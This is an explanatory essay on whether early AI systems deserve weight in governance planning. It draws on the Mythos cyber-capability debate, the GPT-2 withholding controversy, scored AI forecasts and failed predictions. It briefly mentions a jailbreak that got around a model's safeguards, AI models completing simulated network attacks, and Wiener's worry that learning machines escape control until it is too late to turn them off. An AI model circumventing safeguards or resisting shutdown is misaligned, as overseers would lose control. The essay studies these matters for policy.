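# Should early AI systems be taken seriously when planning governance for advanced AI?

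## What does it mean to dismiss an AI system as a gimmick?

People have called AI systems toys, tricks and publicity stunts since the first programs that played board games. The label matters for policy because people who use it often also conclude that rules for much more capable AI can wait. Some researchers reply that people can learn a good deal about later systems from early ones, and that governments will be too late if they wait for highly capable AI before starting on rules. Their critics think that planning for speculative machines takes attention away from the harm AI does now.

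A case from 2026 illustrates how much the label "gimmick" can cover. On April 7, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws that it gave access only to selected partners. One of the programs scanned was curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet that has more than twenty billion installations. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After reviewing them for some hours, the curl security team kept one, which was of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), called the excitement around the model an "amazingly successful marketing stunt".

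Stenberg's complaint was only that Mythos did not seem much better than the AI tools before it. To dismiss an AI system, in the sense used in this debate, is to make the broader judgement that it is impressive but does not matter for policy. In the same post, Stenberg wrote that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than any older kind of code analyser, that such tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and that a project which does without them leaves attackers time to find what its own developers missed.

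### The basic terms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Mythos Preview, describes it as a large language model and the company's "most capable frontier model to date", and reports a large increase in scores on many benchmarks. A language model learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of writing, and can then answer questions, write code or, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the label soon moves to newer models.

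A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated. Some people concluded from early comparisons that Mythos Preview was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, attributes that impression partly to saturated benchmarks and partly to scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Harder tests that came out later showed a large gap between the two models.

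Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though its definition is not settled. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* follows the term from 2002, when the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought it into use to distinguish their goal from narrow AI. Goertzel's definition required self-understanding and autonomous self-control. In 2008 Legg and a co-author dropped these inner qualities and described an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a scheme from Google DeepMind does not require autonomy. People can therefore fully agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

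For planning, the looser term "advanced AI" is more useful than "AGI". It refers to AI much more capable than the systems in use at the time of planning, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. A system is "early" relative to the more capable ones that come after it. Governance covers the laws, standards, agencies, tests and company commitments through which people steer how AI is made and used.

### Three claims in one word

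The word "gimmick" conflates three claims about a system: that it does not really do what it seems to do, that it will not lead to anything further, and that no one needs to act on it now. People hold each of these claims without the others.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Mythos was overrated but still wanted regulation. His post *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* objected that the model was tested with a protective layer called sandboxing switched off, which made its task easier than a real attacker's; that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what it did; and that it was an incremental improvement on its predecessors. The post nevertheless took the demonstration as proof "that we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order". The sceptical premise can even strengthen the case for action,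 because a skill is easier to contain when it is confined to one company's restricted model than when many models have it. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* notes that existing models, given more computing power and direction, also seem able to find many serious flaws, and suggests that this should, if anything, make people more worried.

One can also doubt where AI is heading while respecting what it already does. In a 2023 analysis, the London policy institute Chatham House called it indisputable that algorithms work well in web search, marketing and some computer vision. But it denied that victories at chess, go or StarCraft prove anything about the physical world or about settings where safety is critical, and it thought AI's persistent failures might turn out to be inherent limits. It still expected AI to succeed someday at tasks that AI then did badly,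 though it held that no one knew which tasks or when. It also wrote approvingly of moratoriums on certain uses, such as live biometric surveillance, so it was not recommending that governments do nothing.

Arthur Samuel was an early example of someone who believed in the technology but saw nothing to guard against. His checkers program learned from experience and became one of the best-known early successes of AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had used such programs to argue that learning machines could be dangerous. Samuel replied in the journal *Science* in September 1960, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that "A machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that barring the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". His view changed little with age. Commenting later on another of Wiener's papers, in *The Future of Automatic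 Machinery*, Samuel granted that machines had gone further than Wiener envisioned, but remarked that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Tests of a system bear directly only on the claim about what it really does. For Mythos Preview, the results are mixed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders, and the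 model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

Stenberg's finding of a single low-severity flaw in curl and AISI's finding can both be right, and an announcement can be both good marketing and largely accurate. Epoch AI separates two skills that an attacker needs: discovering a weakness, and developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend on exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, but could not tell whether the model was ahead on discovery. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The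 curl scan tested discovery, on some of the most heavily audited code in the world, which other AI tools had already searched.

Two months after the first post, Marcus observed in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic was now selling the model with some guardrails. This is a fair point against the panic, but it is weak evidence of how capable the model is. As 80,000 Hours noted, the safeguards may have worked, breaches may have gone unnoticed, or attackers may have been slow.

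### The argument against dismissal

The general case against dismissing AI systems as gimmicks rests on four premises, and critics dispute part of each. The case does not depend on any particular system being as good as its makers believe.

1. *Early systems carry information about later ones.* Critics deny that success in one setting is good evidence about other settings, let alone about machines of a very different order.
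2. *Governance takes long to build.* Critics deny that it must, since governments already hold powers that they can turn on a new technology at short notice.
3. *No unmistakable signal will come in time.* Critics deny that advanced AI would arrive unannounced, and expect tests, accidents or the slow spread of the technology to give notice.
4. *Early planning costs less than it is worth.* Critics deny this because rules for a technology that may never exist can misfire, and because, on what has become known as the distraction argument, such planning draws attention and money away from present harms.

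The conclusion is that governments should begin to plan for advanced AI while they have only early systems to go on.

The premises about lead time and warning have to be assessed together. Suppose a working set of rules takes L years to build, and an unmistakable signal would come W years before anyone needs them. Waiting for the signal is safe only if W is at least as large as L. If the rules take five years and the signal comes two years ahead, those who waited go three years without the rules they need. A critic therefore has to show only that the warning would be long enough to build the rules, not that governance is fast and warnings ample. Even if the warning would be too short, planning now is worthwhile only if the harm the rules would prevent in the missing years, weighted by the chance that the feared systems arrive at all, exceeds the burden of the early work. Information from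 early systems bears both on that chance and on whether planners end up writing rules for the wrong kind of machine.

Events around Mythos offer evidence for both sides. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and on its more widely available sibling, Fable 5. The journalist Mike Masnick (2026) recounts in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that Anthropic had only just released the two models and shut off access after the government acted. The trigger was a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. A state can therefore act against an AI system very quickly. But the government used an existing trade power, which can halt a product but does not supply testing bodies, technical standards and trained staff. The argument that governance is slow is about these.

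Warnings are just as hard to assess. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued one that same month. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the alliance expected models built for hacking within months and wanted a response from the whole of society. A critic can reasonably say that this is exactly the notice that, according to the argument, will never come. Defenders would answer that an official warning is far from an unmistakable signal, since well-informed people had just spent two months disagreeing about whether Mythos was a leap at all. *agi (disambiguation)* predicts that AGI will arrive in much the same way: some company will declare it, everyone will argue over whether it counts, and the outside world will look as it did the day before.

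### From checkers to language models

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned against dismissing the dangers of learning machines, citing checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and learning. Many people, he complained, had "pooh-poohed" these dangers because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone put in. Samuel's reply, four months later, restated that assumption almost word for word. Wiener argued that a program that learns to beat its programmer has already escaped the programmer's full control. Because it works faster than people can follow, their criticism may come long after it is of any use, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

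Wiener then moved from checkers to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. This step from checkers to missiles is the boldest form of the premise about early systems. It depends on a shared mechanism, a machine that learns to maximise a score someone else has written down, and not on checkers being important. The obituary *Arthur Samuel* compares game-playing programs to the fruit fly in genetics, which biologists study because it is cheap and breeds fast. Games make it easy to compare the machine's performance with a person's.

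In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it had begun "to wear thin", now that programs played draughts and proved simple theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have. Good then imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would be many times as expensive, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost little more, and it could design something better still. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which shows that someone can be right about what an early system could lead to and still have very little idea when it will happen.

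Today people make the argument about language models. *agi (disambiguation)* laments that many serious thinkers about politics and society still regard these models as "buggy auto-complete". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) asks policymakers to treat the accelerating improvement in AI's hacking ability, and not just Mythos, as a national security risk. AISI reasons similarly. Two years before its tests, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and it expects later models to be stronger still, so it advises organisations to invest in defence now. Both arguments rest on the trend across models and don't depend on Mythos itself being exceptional.

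That is also why "early" has become a relative word. Mythos Preview was at the frontier in April 2026 and had a successor by June. The security reports sent to curl changed almost as fast. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a shift from "stupid AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports, to "high quality chaos", and dates it only to "maybe at some point in March 2026". By late May, Stenberg said reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and their quality was higher than ever before (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). In the autumn, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced an early release to fix all 22, one of them rated high severity, a rating curl had given to only two flaws since 2021.

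The tools still overstated their findings. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that when a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 more as ordinary bugs. Anyone whose final judgment of AI security reports in 2025 was "slop" would have described that year's reports quite well but been badly prepared for the next year's.

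## How have past judgements of early AI systems turned out?

Many dismissals of AI soon went out of date, such as the verdict that AI-written security reports to curl were "slop", and many confident promises failed. Because either side can easily find many examples of the other's mistakes, the most useful cases are those in which people wrote down a probability beforehand and someone checked it afterwards.

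### The AI effect

People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

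Critics are sometimes right to drop a test of general intelligence after an AI system passes it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned something true about chess. But if critics revise their tests after every success, no performance could ever count as evidence. One way to tell whether a sceptic has learned something or is only protecting their view is to check whether they said in advance what would change their mind.

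Whether a skill counts as intelligence hardly matters for policy. A program that finds security flaws is just as useful to an attacker even if everyone agrees that it is only computation.

### The reception of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor had. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code, and release only a technical paper and a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

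OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and produced a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar topics. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time to discuss the implications of such systems. It also suggested that governments start measuring progress in AI capabilities, which only makes sense if the worry was mostly about GPT-2's successors.

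Many researchers criticised OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, tweeted that it was "Malicious BS", according to The Verge's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). Anandkumar argued that secrecy hurts academics with few resources and does little to stop malicious people, who can rebuild the model from published ideas.

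The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made a more careful version of the complaint in a blog post that week, criticizing the announcement more than the technology. Lipton found the results "interesting but not surprising", a step along a path the whole community was already on, and thought any of tens of other labs might produce something similar within a month or two. But Lipton agreed that machines that fabricate realistic text pose some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, after training a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. When a reader defended OpenAI, Lipton replied that a "PR stunt" was the wrong vehicle for a serious discussion of misuse.

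Others disagreed about the effects of fake text. An essay in the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, predicted that people would learn to be more sceptical of it, as they had with Photoshopped images. In the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

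OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November 2019. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Vanya Cohen, a Brown University master's graduate who had built an open copy, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

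Meanwhile, outside partners studied how GPT-2 could be misused. In a study by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when the full model came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

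Critics who called GPT-2 "nothing special" in 2019 were mostly right on the questions debated at the time. The model was an incremental advance, others could copy it, and its release did no visible harm. But their verdict was a much worse guide to what came next. OpenAI had guessed that performance would keep rising with more data and computing power, and had named writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents as likely uses. Within four years it had turned a descendant of GPT-2 into ChatGPT.

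The misuse that OpenAI feared has also occurred, though propaganda has so far been modest in scale. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One produced comments and images that blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified drew little or no engagement. This gives some support to the Photoshop comparison, but not strong support, because a company can most easily see misuse on its own service, and campaigns that fool everyone are the hardest to find.

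### Forecasts scored afterwards

Nobody asked the critics of GPT-2 for probabilities, so it is hard to settle how wrong they were. Participants in forecasting contests do give probabilities, which makes their errors easier to measure.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. When Steinhardt's group published MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

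The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, about the level they had expected for 2025. The record score came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so the miss would have looked much smaller a day earlier. Progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, also beat the forecast. Progress was slower than forecast on the one benchmark that measured robustness, meaning how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

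Forecasters who adjusted after the miss did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the forecast Steinhardt had registered a year earlier. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. Two questions are thin evidence about who forecasts best, but the results suggest that the error was correctable.

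The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It gathered forecasts from 169 people, some of them domain experts and the others superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems in fact achieved:

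| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So their low AI forecasts did not come from general pessimism about technology. The four AI results are not independent, however, because language models improved faster than people expected, which probably accounts for most of the misses.

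People who expect rapid progress do not necessarily overestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was close to the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%), too low on a benchmark of hacking tasks (62% against 82%), and too high on one of software repairs (88% against 80.9%).

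The group made larger errors outside the benchmarks, with some forecasts too low and others too high. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Tests that stopped being hard

Chollet, who had criticised the GPT-2 announcement, later designed ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests that are easy for people and were meant to be hard for AI. In April 2025, a sceptic predicted in an online forum that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on January 1, 2030. The first reason listed was that frontier models did poorly on such tests. The sceptic wrote that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, would be mostly flat, and that even the best recent models scored below 5%.

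That was a fair account of the scores at the time. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result quoted from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap between those two figures shows that a score depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

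Humanity's Last Exam has a similar history. *A Benchmark of Expert-level Academic Questions* explains that the exam's makers wrote its 2,500 questions because leading models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. In early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

One reply to the sceptic in 2025 explains much of this pattern. People who design a benchmark usually pick tasks that current models fail, so a low score soon after release is weak evidence of how long the test will stay difficult. There will nearly always be some new test on which the best AI scores close to zero, so anyone looking for apparent evidence that AI isn't improving can find it. But companies also work hard to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, so a high score can overstate how much a model has improved elsewhere.

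The sceptic had also anticipated part of this. In the discussion of the post, they wrote that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 within a few years would show incremental progress, and that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. The prediction about 2030 is therefore still open, but one of the reasons for it no longer holds.

AI success in research mathematics would be harder to dismiss as the result of practising for a test. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, thought people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. Soon afterwards, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of the problems or give substantial help. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

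In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems, was proved with AI in November. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. Some of the experts' low forecasts relied on a rule that two years must pass before the institute awards a prize, so their 10% was not purely a judgement about mathematics. Others rested on the argument that these problems need deep new concepts that the current kind of AI could not supply.

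By the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Promises that failed

The opposite error, overestimating how fast AI will progress, is at least as old. In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, about thirty years too early. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within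 three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

Simon and Minsky knew the early systems as well as anyone, and they had seen programs prove theorems and solve algebra problems. They assumed the remaining abilities would come as easily, but ordinary skills such as seeing and understanding speech turned out to be much harder than algebra. Anyone who argues from early systems to later ones has to explain why they are not making the same mistake.

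In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, radiologists were still in demand and there was no sign that AI would soon take over their jobs. Hinton had equated reading scans with doing the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and answer for their diagnoses, so software can become very good at reading scans without replacing them.

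Driverless cars came later than predicted for another reason. Prototypes could handle most driving years before anyone could trust them in rare situations. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors planned a commercial service in San Francisco for 2019, and stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

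By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, Fortune reported that month. The sceptic who called progress in this field "dismal" in April 2025 now looks about as wrong as Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis. But rare situations still cause problems. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

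Leaders of AI companies still make promises like these. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September it was writing well under half.

### What such a list can prove

Those who warn against dismissing early systems cite the Wright brothers and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted their own breakthroughs a few years before making them. Sceptics cite Simon and Minsky, whose predictions about AI were too optimistic. Hand-picked examples can refute a sweeping claim, such as that experts always see a breakthrough coming or that AI always arrives later than promised. But they cannot show how often dismissals turn out to be wrong, because nobody has counted the correct ones, and people who dismissed the many AI products that failed are seldom quoted.

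Scored forecasts avoid most of this problem because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. But the organisers still chose what to ask, and they mostly chose written tests with clear right answers, where language models have improved fastest. The superforecasters might have looked more accurate in a tournament about household robots.

Still, the two sides have made different kinds of errors, and the difference is useful to planners. Since 2021, people who dismissed AI have mostly been wrong about whether and how soon a skill would appear, while people who oversold it over the past decade have mostly been wrong about how quickly a skill would change a profession or self-driving cars would fill the roads. The recent record therefore counts against a government assuming that the next model will fail at whatever the current one fails at, or that a whole occupation will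 vanish within five years of an impressive demonstration. AI companies' revenue is an exception to the pattern of overselling, because even enthusiasts guessed too low.

None of this shows how dangerous advanced AI would be. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions, including those about AI benchmark results, and their estimates of existential risk.

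Some dismissals have become very hard to defend. One is Samuel's view that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, at least if it means that machines cannot discover what their makers did not know. Another is any argument that relies on a low score on a new benchmark. In December 2026, it is still reasonable to think that a particular announcement is mostly marketing, as Lipton did in 2019, or that dates predicted by company leaders should be treated with strong skepticism. It is also reasonable to think that high scores do not guarantee reliable work in unusual conditions, as Waymo's trouble on the freeways illustrates.

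The broadest dismissal, that AGI is far off, has not yet been tested. In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

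## When does an early system tell us anything about later ones?

Herbert Simon's predictions failed even though the programs that inspired them worked. In 1957, a program that Simon helped write proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic. His mistake was to generalize from proving theorems to everything else that people do. A government that plans for advanced AI because of what today's models can do is generalizing in a similar way, and whether that is reasonable depends on what connects today's models to later ones.

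### The first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looked at four areas of AI research: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In nearly all of them he found early success on easy tasks, followed by disappointment. Programmers quickly built a mechanical dictionary, for example, but after five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, the main result was a better understanding of how hard translation is. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel observed that many problems had been solved early on, but that they were the simplest ones.

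Two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first person to climb a tree "could claim tangible progress toward flight to the moon". He later called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel.

The possibility of a discontinuity is a stronger objection to learning from early systems than the claim that progress will slow down. Dreyfus asked whether AI was on a continuum, like a vehicle that gets harder to accelerate as it nears the speed of light, or facing a discontinuity, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. On a continuum, early systems at least show the direction of later progress, but if there is a discontinuity, improving them teaches us nothing about the different kind of system that would be needed.

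Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar argument about modern systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She listed four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, and the first was that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps. When a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, she wrote, people "often assume the field is that much further along toward general AI". Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle they overlook is common sense, which includes vast everyday knowledge and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations.

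Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems, only three years after calling its models good at grade-school math. The solution took the models 88 hours. Mukunda still warns against simply projecting this trend forward, because learning more gets harder the more you know. That is a reason to expect later gains to take more effort, but it doesn't make the earlier ones irrelevant.

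Anyone who claims a discontinuity should be able to say where it is, and critics have often put it in the wrong place. Dreyfus argued that good chess players sense which part of the board matters, because the possible lines of play multiply too fast to enumerate. Deep Blue later beat the world champion mostly by searching through them. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Mitchell has also been surprised by how far AI had come through training on human language and images. "I never would've dreamed it," she said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

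Still, Dreyfus was right on an important point, since neither the chess programs of his day nor Deep Blue led to general intelligence. He thought further progress in the hardest areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the human brain. Instead, it came from a different sort of program, the neural network, which is loosely inspired by the brain but runs on digital computers.

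### What a single feat can teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in a 2017 essay that impressive feats mislead people. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overrated, because a simple trick is enough to do them. We may therefore learn from a feat that the task was easy, but very little about AI.

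Deep Blue won with techniques that were hard to apply to anything else, so Yudkowsky thought its win mainly showed that chess does not need general intelligence.

He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Judging from the paper describing its design, it seemed to him that DeepMind had applied fairly general techniques to Go. He concluded that existing methods would go further than he had expected. He also concluded that the human brain's way of learning was less special than he had thought, since he would have expected the brain to be especially good at Go. He did not think AlphaGo's method would lead to AGI by itself. He also did not think anyone could know whether AGI reliably follows a Go victory within ten years, because we can't observe many Earths and count how often it does.

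Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 methods for building AI. Twenty are general, meaning that they would work on a wide range of tasks, and the other 80 are narrow. If you pick one at random, the chance that it is general is 20%. Now suppose that it wins at chess, as 90% of general methods and 60% of narrow ones would. Since 18 general methods and 48 narrow ones would win, the chance that yours is general rises to 18 out of 66, or about 27%. The win is only weak evidence of generality, because most narrow methods would win too.

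| Invented observation | Probability if the method is general | Probability if it is not | Chance that it is general, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wins at chess | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| It loses at chess | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| It succeeds at one or more of ten tasks, and we hear only that | almost 100% | 89% | 22% |
| It succeeds at many unrelated tasks | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| It succeeds at many tasks, but had practised all of them | 80% | 40% | 33% |

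In the third row, people publicise only successes. A narrow method with a 20% chance at each of ten tasks has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, so news of a single success hardly changes the odds. Success at many unrelated tasks (fourth row) is much better evidence, because a narrow method would very rarely achieve it. That evidence weakens quickly if the tasks were not really new to the system (last row).

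AlphaGo's success, like Deep Blue's, might only have shown that the game was easier than people had thought. The best way to check is to try the same method on something else. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. That moved the evidence some way from the first row of the table towards the fourth, though the three board games are still related tasks.

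### When an early system is informative

An early system can be evidence about a later one only if the two have something in common. Four possible similarities matter most, and each supports a different inference.

1. *A general method.* If the same way of building a system works on many unrelated tasks, success at some of them is evidence about others.
2. *Gains that follow from more inputs.* If a system improves when its developers add data and computing power, they can get a better one by buying more of both, without waiting for a new idea.
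3. *A shared mechanism.* If later systems work in the same way, the early one is evidence of how they will behave and fail.
4. *The same developers and incentives.* If similar organisations build the later systems for similar reasons, their conduct now is evidence of their conduct later.

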